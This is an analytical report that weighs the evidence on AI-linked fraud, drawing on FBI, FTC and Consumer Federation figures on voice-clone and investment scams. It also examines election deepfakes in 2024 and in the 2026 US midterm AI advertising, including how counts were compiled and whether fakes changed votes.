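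Starling, a British bank, ran a similar survey in 2024 to encourage families to agree on a secret phrase. It found that 28% of British adults, about 15 million people, believed a voice-clone scam had targeted them in the past year. In 2024 British banks recorded about 186,000 cases of fraud of all kinds in which the victim was tricked into making a bank transfer. Even if all of those cases had begun with a cloned voice, only about one in eighty of those 15 million people would have paid by transfer and told their bank. Unreported cases would raise that proportion, but hardly to McAfee's 77%.

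The respondents probably answered honestly, but they had no reliable way to tell whether a voice was cloned. In a University of California, Berkeley, study published in 2025, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified clones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people must therefore have reported a human voice as a clone, and others must have heard a clone without reporting it.

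### The FBI's first figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime. It introduced an "AI Related" label for 2025, and the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, gave the first results. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) carried the label. They accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. AI-linked loss here means money lost in a fraud that the victim or an investigator said involved AI, which is roughly what the label records.

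| Type of crime | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | All losses of this type | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | $363m | 3.5% |
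| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $122m | 2.4% |
| All types, including those not shown | 22,364 | $893.3m | $20,877m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-linked losses. According to the FBI, criminals use AI to run thousands of differently worded chats at once, and they post videos of celebrities or chief executives endorsing a scheme. Victims pay into a fake trading platform that shows invented profits. When they try to withdraw their money, the criminals demand taxes and fees.

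In business email compromise, someone posing as a boss or supplier persuades an employee to transfer money, sometimes backing up the email with a cloned voice on the phone. The employment cases often involve job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews. These applicants usually want access to the employer's network, so the $12.6 million in losses is probably a poor measure of how serious the problem is.

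AI-linked complaints involved about $39,900 on average, against $20,700 for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI makes every fraud more lucrative, because investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, accounts for 19% of AI-linked complaints and only 7% of all complaints. In romance fraud, AI-linked cases were smaller on average, at about $30,400 against $40,100.

People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-linked total, a figure that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, highlighted in its summary. That is 39% of AI-linked losses, but the same age group accounts for 37% of all losses, so the figures do not suggest that AI fraud is aimed mainly at older people.

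The FBI lists the family emergency call as a "distress" scam, with losses of "over $5 million". It is unclear whether that figure covers only calls involving AI. The FBI explicitly ties its $19 million figure for romance fraud to AI, but the sentence giving the $5 million mentions only distress scams. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, repeated the number in a passage on voice cloning, as though every case had involved it. If the whole $5 million is AI-linked, the calls account for 0.6% of AI-linked losses and about one dollar in every 4,200 that people reported losing to online crime. If the figure covers all distress scams, the AI-linked part is smaller.

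Some fake family calls may be counted in other categories. The FBI files the grandparent scam under confidence and romance fraud, but an analyst might reasonably code a fake kidnapping as extortion. AI-linked losses in both categories total $22 million, or 2.5% of all AI-linked losses, and most of that must come from romance scams and other extortion. The FBI's breakdown by crime type omits 8,868 AI-linked complaints and $95 million in losses without explanation. If all of that money had also gone to fake relatives, the share could reach 13%, but there is no reason to think it did.

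DeStefano refused to pay, so her call would have added nothing to these losses, although it made her believe for several minutes that someone had kidnapped her child. Children also add little to the totals. Complainants aged 17 or under filed 355 AI-linked complaints and lost $126,000 between them. Family calls account for a small part of the losses in the FBI's figures, but the figures do not measure fright, which may be what people have in mind when they tell pollsters they worry about such calls.

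### What the AI label counts

The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint can qualify even when the criminals used no AI. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for a fraudulent trading platform called "Quantum AI", which scammers promoted with a deepfake of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Someone who lost money to that platform through an ordinary web page would still have to mention AI to name it. AI is a popular investment, which makes it attractive to fraudsters. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, describes lawsuits against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products could make for customers.

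Only 63 copyright and counterfeiting complaints mention AI, but they account for $10.1 million, or 38% of all losses in that category. Some may come from people who say an AI system copied their work, which would not be AI fraud in the ordinary sense. The FBI also gives two different figures for AI-linked losses involving cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another. The AI figures are therefore approximate even as totals of what people reported.

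On the other hand, victims often do not know that AI was involved. The FBI reports investment losses of more than $8 billion, of which $632 million were linked to AI, and takes the difference as showing that many victims don't realise how much AI is used against them. The difference does not show this, because it would be the same if criminals had used AI in 7% of investment fraud and every victim had noticed.

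Better evidence comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, which contacts people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. According to SecureWorld, it notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed. People who don't notice the fraud won't notice any AI software behind it either. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? showed two deepfake videos and two real ones to a representative sample of 514 adults. Its *Ultra-realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* reports that hundreds of them could not identify the fakes.

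One calculation can correct for both missed and mistaken attributions. Let r be the share of AI-assisted losses whose victims mention AI, and f the share of AI-labelled losses in which the criminals used no AI. The true AI-assisted loss is then the labelled loss multiplied by (1 − f)/r. The table shows what share of all reported losses would involve AI under several assumed values of r and f, chosen to show the range.

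| Share of AI-assisted losses whose victims mention AI | No false labels | A quarter of labelled losses false |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Half | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| One in five | 21% | 16% |
| One in ten | 43% | 32% |

Nobody has measured r, and the estimate depends heavily on it. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, which is right only if fewer scams are wrongly labeled as AI than are missed. That is probably the case, because a victim who exchanges text messages for three months with a chatbot posing as a financial adviser has almost no way to detect it, and AI is cheapest to use for text.

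Victims of fake family calls usually learn of the fraud within hours, as soon as they reach the relative, and they have reason to suspect cloning because they heard a familiar voice. They should therefore recognise AI much more often than victims of investment chats do. If so, correcting for unrecognised AI would add mostly to investment fraud, and these calls' share of AI-assisted losses would fall below 0.6%.

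Some of these victims would have lost their money to a human scammer anyway, so the change in total losses matters too. The totals reported to IC3 show no surge that began with ChatGPT. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and have grown by between 21% and 33% a year since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom inflated losses in the earlier years, so AI may still have pushed later losses above what they would otherwise have been.

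### Most victims never complain

The FTC has tried harder than most agencies to estimate how much fraud goes unreported. In one study it uses, the economist Keith Anderson pooled several FTC surveys and found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Most of these frauds involved small sums.

The FTC also draws on a more direct test of how often victims report fraud. Researchers obtained the customer records of nine companies that the FTC had sued and checked how many of the affected customers appeared in the FTC's database of consumer reports. The share was 2.0% in cases with an average loss under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives an estimate of total losses, so someone who reports losing $500 represents 50 people, and someone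 who reports losing $5,000 represents about 15.

In testimony, the FTC estimated that fraud cost American consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with about $12.8 billion in reported losses. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC's estimate is $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion reported.

The upper figure is eight times the lower mainly because nobody knows how often people report very large losses. Each of the nine companies had taken less than $10,000 per customer on average. Yet losses above $100,000 made up 68% of the money that older adults reported losing in 2024, but only 5% of their loss reports. The FTC is therefore extrapolating from small frauds to the large losses that largely determine its totals. Someone who has lost a house may be far more likely to call the authorities than someone who has lost $80 on fake boots, or may be too ashamed to tell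 anyone.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, uses a simpler correction for unreported losses. Its report *The Scam Economy* (2026) put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, against $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. Its update for 2025 gives $148.2 billion, and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Each estimate is about seven times the FBI's figure, so the federation in effect assumes that one dollar in seven gets reported. The AI losses are part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI's AI label marks complaints already in its total, although the blog beSpacific describes them as "another" $6.3 billion.

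| Assumption about reporting | AI-linked losses, 2025 | Distress calls, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is reported | $0.9bn | $5m |
| One dollar in seven is reported | $6.3bn | $35m |
| 6.7% is reported | $13.3bn | $75m |
| 6.7% is reported, but only 2.0% for distress calls | $13.5bn | $250m |

The rows that use the FTC's rates are questionable because those rates describe a database that pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI. The share of fraud reported to the FBI alone should be lower. But the FBI's total includes businesses, which probably report large thefts much more often than individuals do. Applying 6.7% to all the losses the FBI recorded would imply over $300 billion a year, about 1% of American economic output and well above the FTC's own highest estimate for consumers in 2024. The $13.3 billion estimate for AI is equally doubtful.

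Multiplying losses from every kind of fraud by the same factor to correct for underreporting changes the dollar amounts but not the shares. AI-linked fraud remains 4.3% of the total whether one dollar in seven or one in fifteen gets reported. The shares change only if victims of one fraud report less often than victims of another, as in the last row of the table. Even there, distress calls account for 1.9% of AI-linked losses. For that share to reach 10%, losses to distress calls would have to be about twenty times less likely to enter the AI-linked count than losses to other AI fraud.

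The Office for National Statistics asks a random sample of households in England and Wales about crimes against them, so its survey includes victims who never complained to anyone. It has found that fewer than one fraud in seven reaches the police or the national fraud-reporting centre. This is close to the Consumer Federation's assumption, though the federation counts dollars rather than frauds. British banks must also now refund most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to a limit, which gives people a strong reason to report. However, the banks' figures for 2024 do not separate out frauds that used AI, so British data can help to estimate how much fraud goes unreported but not what share of it involves AI.

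The FTC notes that most victims tell only their family and friends. Pachur's finding that people judge the frequency of deaths by cases in their own circle may also apply to fraud. A story like DeStefano's, in which a parent sees through the call in time, is easier to tell than one about losing a pension to a fake trading app. People would then hear least about the costliest frauds from those they know, and would think the family call more common than it is.

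### How a blog post became a "study"

The press described AI fraud with far less evidence than the FBI had. Abraham and colleagues mention a blog post on deepfake fraud that several publications presented as research in early 2026.

On 2 February, Atherton published a roundup of the 108 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database had added since the start of November. Some of the events were years old, including one from 2020. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton described a pattern that recurred across countries, in which scammers fake an endorsement by a politician, newsreader or business leader, spread it through social media, and try to get those who respond to send money. Atherton likened this to an "industrial fraud stack".

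About 30 of the 108 incidents concerned fraud, judging by their titles. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who reportedly lost 500 million kronor, roughly $50 million, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of scale. Atherton did not estimate how many frauds use deepfakes or compare the figure with an earlier period. The roundup was one editor's reading of three months of additions.

Four days later, the Guardian ran Aisha Down's article with "study finds" in the headline. On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) credited the claim to "a study by the AI Incident Database". Fraud Intelligence's *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026) called the post the database's "latest report". All three articles relied on one editor's blog post, but a reader who saw the claim in each might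 have taken them for separate confirmations.

Abraham and colleagues see the episode as a sign that the public wants verdicts on whether a harm has become routine, and that anyone who issues one has a responsibility. They have a stake in this, since their method produces such verdicts. They are right that the demand exists, but a journalist could have prevented the error without any new method by asking how many frauds had been examined for the database.

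The FBI's figures, published two months after Atherton's post, partly support it. Atherton correctly identified fake investment endorsements as the dominant form, since investment fraud accounts for most AI-linked losses and the FBI describes the same celebrity videos. The word "default" has much less support. Complaints that mentioned AI covered 7% of investment losses, and they included chatbots and schemes merely named after AI as well as deepfakes. For deepfakes to be the usual method, victims would have to be missing the great majority of them, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

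Only two of the 108 titles in Atherton's list mention an AI voice used for fraud, and neither mentions a relative. A deepfake advertisement stays online where journalists and fact-checkers can find it, but a phone call usually leaves them nothing to examine. A database built from news reports would therefore be a poor guide to scams that clone a relative's voice, whatever the year.

It also captures very little of the fraud within its scope. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) compiles 167 documented cases worldwide from 2019 to 2025, fewer than the AI-linked complaints the FBI received in an average three days of 2025. In May 2026, Atherton reported that the next batch of 109 incidents included 22 synthetic-media scams and consumer frauds, the largest category, and noted that such records are always a fraction of what happens. At the 2025 rate, the FBI receives 22 AI-linked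 complaints about every nine hours.

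## Election deepfakes

Unlike most people who lose money to a fake investment adviser, a voter who believed a fake recording of a candidate may never find out it was fake and would have nobody obvious to complain to. The evidence on election deepfakes therefore consists of lists that journalists and researchers compiled from the news, some figures Meta published about its own platforms and, for 2026, estimates of what American campaigns spent on AI-made advertisements.

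These sources mostly report the number of fakes. The public worries mainly about deception and votes, but the counts do not measure how many people believed the fakes or whether any votes changed.

### The fear before the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, published a ranking of 34 global risks based on severity ratings from about 1,500 experts. "Misinformation and disinformation" ranked first over the next two years. That category covered false information of every kind, though commentators often cite the result as a ranking of AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate category, which ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. The Forum did argue that AI was amplifying false information.

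Surveys that asked about AI directly also found a great deal of worry. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a poll in eight countries, including Brazil, Japan, Britain and the United States, in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. Experts share this fear, unlike the fear of job loss. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion.

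*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, summarises a 2023 Ipsos survey of more than 21,000 people in 29 countries. About three-quarters thought AI was making realistic fake news easier to produce, but only a little over half thought AI would make disinformation worse. In Indonesia the figures were 89% and 45%. Many people evidently thought that fakes could become easier to make without doing much more damage, which is close to the position that sceptical researchers later defended.

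### Counting the fakes of 2024

WIRED kept a running list of known uses of AI in the year's elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan coded all 78 entries for deceptive intent. They counted a fake recording of a candidate saying something the candidate never said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's mistake, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 entries. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 entries, and in 19 of those they seemed to use it only to improve their material.

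Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception worldwide. At least one video in WIRED's list was not made with AI and showed a hired actor.

Intent is reasonable to code, but it doesn't establish whether a fake misled anybody, because other people can repost an image for their own purposes. Donald Trump shared pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, implying that fans of the singer Taylor Swift supported him. Many were AI-generated images from a post labelled as satire, and two were photographs of a real supporter. The person who made the satire and the person who reposted it may have had different intentions, and anyone compiling a list with one row per case has to choose between them.

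The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, kept another list, *Spitting Images*, which reached 133 entries. Staff included a deepfake only if international media or fact-checkers had covered it, or if a second source corroborated a local report. They worked mainly from English-language media and counted a campaign of similar deepfakes as one instance. The list starts in September 2023, so it covers a longer period than WIRED's.

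The largest count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) analysed 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. The researchers sought every reported political use of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video), including voter targeting as well as deepfakes. They gathered the cases from media reports, and a scientific panel vetted them, according to IPIE. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident. Nobody could identify the source in 46% of cases. Candidates and parties produced 25% and foreign actors 20%.

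IPIE adds that 69% of the incidents, about 148, "were described as having a harmful role". That figure reflects how the incidents were portrayed, and a reporter may call a fake harmful without knowing whether anybody believed it. CIVICUS wrongly describes all 215 incidents as "deepfake electoral disinformation", though the total includes legitimate uses. CIVICUS itself reports that 38% of the incidents produced by parties and candidates were beneficial.

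| Source | Count | What it covers | How cases got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 | Known AI uses in 2024 elections, deceptive or not | Journalists at WIRED listed them |
| German Marshall Fund | 133 | Deepfakes and deepfake campaigns since September 2023 | Media or fact-checkers had covered them |
| IPIE | 215 | All reported political uses of generative AI in 50 countries | Media reports, vetted by a panel |

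Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a total of 78 could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the list had many gaps. They find the similar size of the German Marshall Fund's list somewhat reassuring. But both lists depend on press coverage, and the Fund also drew cases from the AI Incident Database, so both could easily miss the same incidents. Researchers at DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, also had to rely on news coverage when they tried to count AI incidents in elections, because campaigns have little reason to admit using AI.

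South Korea's figures provide a rough check on IPIE's count, as California's collision reports did for self-driving cars. A law in force from 29 January 2024 banned campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and the National Election Commission assigned staff to look for them. By 16 February, it had found 129 violations, more than half the number of incidents IPIE found in the world's press in all of 2024. IPIE's highest figure for any country that year was 30, for India and the United States. The figures are not directly comparable, because the commission counted individual posts while IPIE counted incidents, each of which might include many posts.

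### Meta's figure of less than 1%

The figure most often quoted to calm fears about election deepfakes comes from Meta. Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers the election periods in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain, the European Union and several other places.

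Outside fact-checkers choose which posts to rate, so the figure is a share of what they examined, not of what users saw. The numerator includes only AI content on political and social subjects, while the denominator, as Clegg words it, is all fact-checked misinformation, which would include health rumours and celebrity hoaxes. The share would be higher if measured against political misinformation alone, though perhaps still small. Clegg gives no totals, so readers cannot tell whether 1% means hundreds of posts or many thousands, or how many people saw them.

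Other evidence also points to a low share of AI content in election misinformation. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found "cheap fakes", misleading videos or images made without AI, seven times as often as AI content. One cheap fake slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. Another, in India, cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. Fact-checkers may miss more deepfakes than cheap fakes because good deepfakes are harder to detect, but the difference would have to be very large for deepfakes to be the more common kind.

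### How many people believed them

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Lists of deepfakes count them as one case. Nobody knows how many of the people who answered believed the voice was Biden's, or how many of those had intended to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a listener had to believe the president was personally calling to ask them to stay at home.

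Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in Britain for *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). Roughly one in six believed it and about a third were unsure. The video dated from 2018 and had Obama insulting Trump in language he would never have used in public, so a modern fake with a plausible script would probably deceive more people. In a Utah Valley University study, deepfakes scored at least as credible as real videos and moved opinion as much, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

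A deepfake as persuasive as real footage could have a small or a large effect. Most real political videos change few minds, but a real recording of a candidate confessing to a crime could end a career, and a deepfake mistaken for one might do the same. Much depends on what the fake shows and whether voters learn in time that it is false.

### The argument that few votes could change

Simon and Altay argue that even a large number of fakes would do little, so their case does not depend on how few are known. For extra misinformation to affect an election, AI must produce more of it, people must see it, and it must persuade them. They accept the first step for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

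Voters' limited attention is the main constraint on the influence of election deepfakes. They already have more political material than they can read, and most rely on a few trusted sources for news. People who consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out because it fits what they already believe. The internet has long offered them plenty, so a larger supply has no unmet demand to fill. Simon and Altay argue that better quality doesn't help much either, because people judge a video largely by who shared it, so a poor phone recording on the BBC convinces more people than a polished one from a stranger.

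In field experiments on political persuasion, researchers contact randomly chosen voters and compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Tailoring messages to more than a few basic facts about the voter adds little to their effect.

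This evidence is strong for ordinary campaigning but weaker for fabricated scandals. The experiments tested advertisements and canvassers, which tell people roughly what they expect to hear from a party. None tested a fake recording of a candidate plotting a crime. Such a recording circulated in Slovakia two days before the September 2023 election. In it, the leader of a liberal party appeared to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. His party finished second with 18% to the winner's 23%.

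Many accounts say a deepfake swung Slovakia's election, but the result alone cannot show that, since the party it targeted might have lost anyway. The evidence from Indonesia has a similar weakness. The party Golkar used AI to make Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorse its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterwards (NPR, 2024), but he had already led the polls for months. *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (Computing) describes a study that found no conclusive evidence that AI content changed the outcome of any major election in 2024. Small effects remain possible, since no post-election study could have detected them.

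### Trust, denial, local races and women candidates

Several critics accept that deepfakes moved few votes but argue that votes are the wrong thing to measure. One concern is that people will stop believing anything. A source told NPR in December 2024 that the general pollution of information had led people to give up. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported the same worry among experts before the American midterms.

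The best evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in media is modest. Vaccari and Chadwick found that people left uncertain by a deepfake of Obama trusted news on social media less. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake lowered the credibility people gave to all media, even after the researchers told them it was fake. However, the participants saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

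Trust in American elections has fallen. Marist Poll's *Many Americans Confident in Fair Elections This November* (2026) found that 66% of adults were confident their state or local government would run a fair election, down from 76% in October 2024. Confidence dropped from 88% to 72% among Democrats but rose slightly among Republicans, from 67% to 70%. Deepfakes are unlikely to have lowered confidence in one group while raising it in the other, and the change of president between the two polls is a much more likely cause.

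A related worry is that politicians can dismiss real photographs and recordings as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that the Harris campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. No AI system had made the picture, so a database of AI incidents could reasonably leave the episode out. Such claims do more harm the more often politicians make them, even when no deepfake exists.

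Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing scandals as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians recovered some support when they dismissed a written report this way, but not when they dismissed a video. Simon and Altay accept that such denials are a real risk but doubt that AI adds much to it, because politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and their supporters have always been inclined to believe them. The experiments only partly support this view, because denying a video failed when people still regarded video as good evidence, and that may change as fakes improve.

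Local elections are a better objection to the sceptics, who concede part of it. Simon and Altay confine their argument to national elections in broadly democratic countries, and they allow that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may fit best where the race is close and polarised and the parties can reach voters equally well. Town council races often don't meet these conditions. Few reporters cover them, many voters know neither candidate, and in some places the ballot paper shows no party. The average effect of zero comes from general elections, in which party loyalty guides most people. A list of deepfakes compiled from the international press would also be most likely to miss the local ones.

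Deepfakes also harm candidates directly, whether or not they change any votes. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found that in Brazil and Mexico in 2024, people used AI disproportionately against women and LGBTQIA+ candidates, partly through sexual images. Simon and Altay rightly argue that alarm about swayed elections distracts attention from such attacks, which can drive women out of politics. A low estimate of votes changed therefore doesn't show that deepfakes did candidates little harm.

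Some organisations accepted that the effects in 2024 were limited but warned against relaxing. The Munich Security Conference expected the risks to grow as AI became more persuasive and artificial content made up more of what people see. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an American non-profit that assists election authorities, argues that the early evidence does not justify less vigilance. The 2026 American midterms tested part of that warning.

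### The advertisements of 2026

In a Marist poll of 1,591 American adults in early March 2026, 85% said it was "likely" or "very likely" that AI-created political content would spread misleading information about the elections. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites this as evidence of deep concern, but the question was about likelihood, not worry. A single misleading video would also be enough to make the prediction true.

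Respondents to the same poll also named the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, which comes closer to measuring worry. Voter fraud came first with 33%, and misleading information second with 26%. Misleading information had led with 35% in January 2020, before most people had heard of generative AI. So although people expected AI to spread falsehoods, fewer considered falsehoods the main danger than in 2020.

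Campaigns did use AI on a new scale. Michael Franz and Travis Ridout help run the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. In early October they reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads (Franz and Ridout 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*). By 11 October the project had identified about 220 ads with AI material and estimated spending at $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections (Shuham 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). The later total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

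These are estimates of the money spent on showing the ads, so they measure exposure. If a thousand viewings cost $25, a plausible average, $187 million would buy about 7.5 billion viewings, or 28 for each American adult. Viewers in a few contested states would have seen far more. The multiple of 3,000 is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was tiny. AI ads remained a small share of all political advertising. The $187 million is 1.7% of the $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks the market, had forecast for the midterm cycle.

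Republican groups were responsible for most of the AI election ads. Deck puts their share at 90%, while Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, puts it at about 80% up to mid-October. Democrats had also used AI in the Texas primaries, according to PolitiFact, but by autumn they were mostly avoiding it and attacking Republicans for using it.

The ads varied a good deal in how much they could mislead viewers. In April a Republican group released one showing an artificial Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, overstaying his welcome at a birthday party and stabbing at the cake. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes the figure as extremely human-looking, but a viewer who thought the party was real would not have been misled about anything important. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee went further with an artificial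 James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, who spoke to the camera for more than a minute. Daniel Dale of CNN quoted a forensics expert who called the face and voice very good and the result hyper-realistic. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, the Brown ad would probably count as satire and the Talarico ad as deceptive, although both add to the same $187 million.

More than 70% of the 220 ads did not disclose their use of AI, Fortune reported in October. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) treats this as evidence that campaigns were hiding something from voters. Some surely were, but the percentage does not measure deception. An ad might use AI only for background scenery, in which case a missing label would mislead nobody, and a labeled ad can still deceive viewers if the label is too small to notice. To estimate how many people the ads deceived, researchers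 would have to show them to a sample of voters and ask what they believed afterwards.

Advertising totals also leave out covert material. American lawmakers have attributed deepfakes of celebrities to Russia, and posting such videos for free leaves no spending to record. In its 2024 report, Meta said that covert networks had made only incremental gains from generative AI and that most struggled to build a real audience. But it also noted that fake videos linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps, where its staff could have studied them.

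### Did the ads change votes?

NPR reported in late November 2026 that the AI ads had not swayed voters. The strength of that conclusion depends on the evidence for how candidates would have done without the ads, which election results alone cannot provide. If a candidate ran AI ads and lost 48% to 52%, the ads could have gained a point, narrowing a 47% to 53% defeat, or lost a point by annoying people. Parties also tend to spend most where they are in trouble, so heavy spending can accompany defeat even when it helps.

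Asking voters whether they saw an ad, and how they voted, runs into trouble with numbers. Suppose that researchers compare equal groups of voters who did and did not see an ad, in a race where support is near 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 3.92 / d²

people. For a difference of one percentage point, d is 0.01 and n is about 39,000. A survey of 1,500 people with half in each group could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points, which would be an astonishing effect for any advertisement. If such a survey found nothing, it would rule out a landslide and leave room for the one or two points that decide close races. The groups would also have to be alike, and campaigns show their ads to voters whom they have chosen with care. Only random assignment gets round that.

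Claims that the ads worked are no better supported. Political strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that the ads appeared to be effective, but strategists sell advertising, and their impressions have the same problem. The Democrats were betting that the ads would not work. Talarico answered with an ad in which he walked among television sets showing the AI attacks and said he did not need AI because the truth about his opponent was bad enough. Another of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." Such replies could cancel an effect that a study of the attack ad alone would find.

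Most sponsors would presumably have run attack ads anyway, so the effect of AI is the difference between an AI ad and the conventional one it replaced. Ordinary ads persuade so little that this difference is most likely close to zero in a general election. That estimate rests mostly on studies from before AI ads existed, and the Talarico monologue is different enough from an ordinary attack ad that the estimate might not apply to it.

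### Whether rules kept the 2024 count low

If laws and platforms suppressed deepfakes in 2024, that year's low counts would partly reflect the success of the warnings rather than show that they were wrong. CIVICUS lists many measures that might have helped, but cautions that they are not definitive explanations and that much of the information came from the platforms themselves.

The laws on its list are poor candidates. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, two months after the European Parliament election, and its labelling duties for deepfakes were not due to apply until 2026. Japan passed its law in 2025, India's was still a draft, and Australia's government withdrew its bill. South Korea's general AI law is also on the list, but a separate election law applied to the April vote. Officials' findings under that election law suggest that a ban can raise the recorded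 count by prompting people to look for deepfakes.

More American states restricted AI in campaign ads in 2026 than in 2024. FiftyPlusOne reports that at least 29 now do, but many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and most only require a label on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. Spending on AI ads still rose sharply, though it might have risen more without these laws.

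Platforms' safeguards may have prevented some election deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates in the month before the 2024 US election. Meta also required advertisers to disclose AI use in certain cases and joined other companies in a pledge to prevent deceptive AI content. The refusals suggest that many people tried to make such pictures, but they don't show that 590,000 deepfakes were prevented. One person can try repeatedly, many requests were probably jokes, and anyone refused could use another company's tool.

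The prevalence of cheap fakes is also inconclusive. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI was unnecessary because, by their estimate, all 39 deceptive cases could have been made without it for a few hundred dollars at most. But if platforms had made AI fakes harder to produce or spread, people would have turned to cheap fakes, giving the same seven-to-one ratio.

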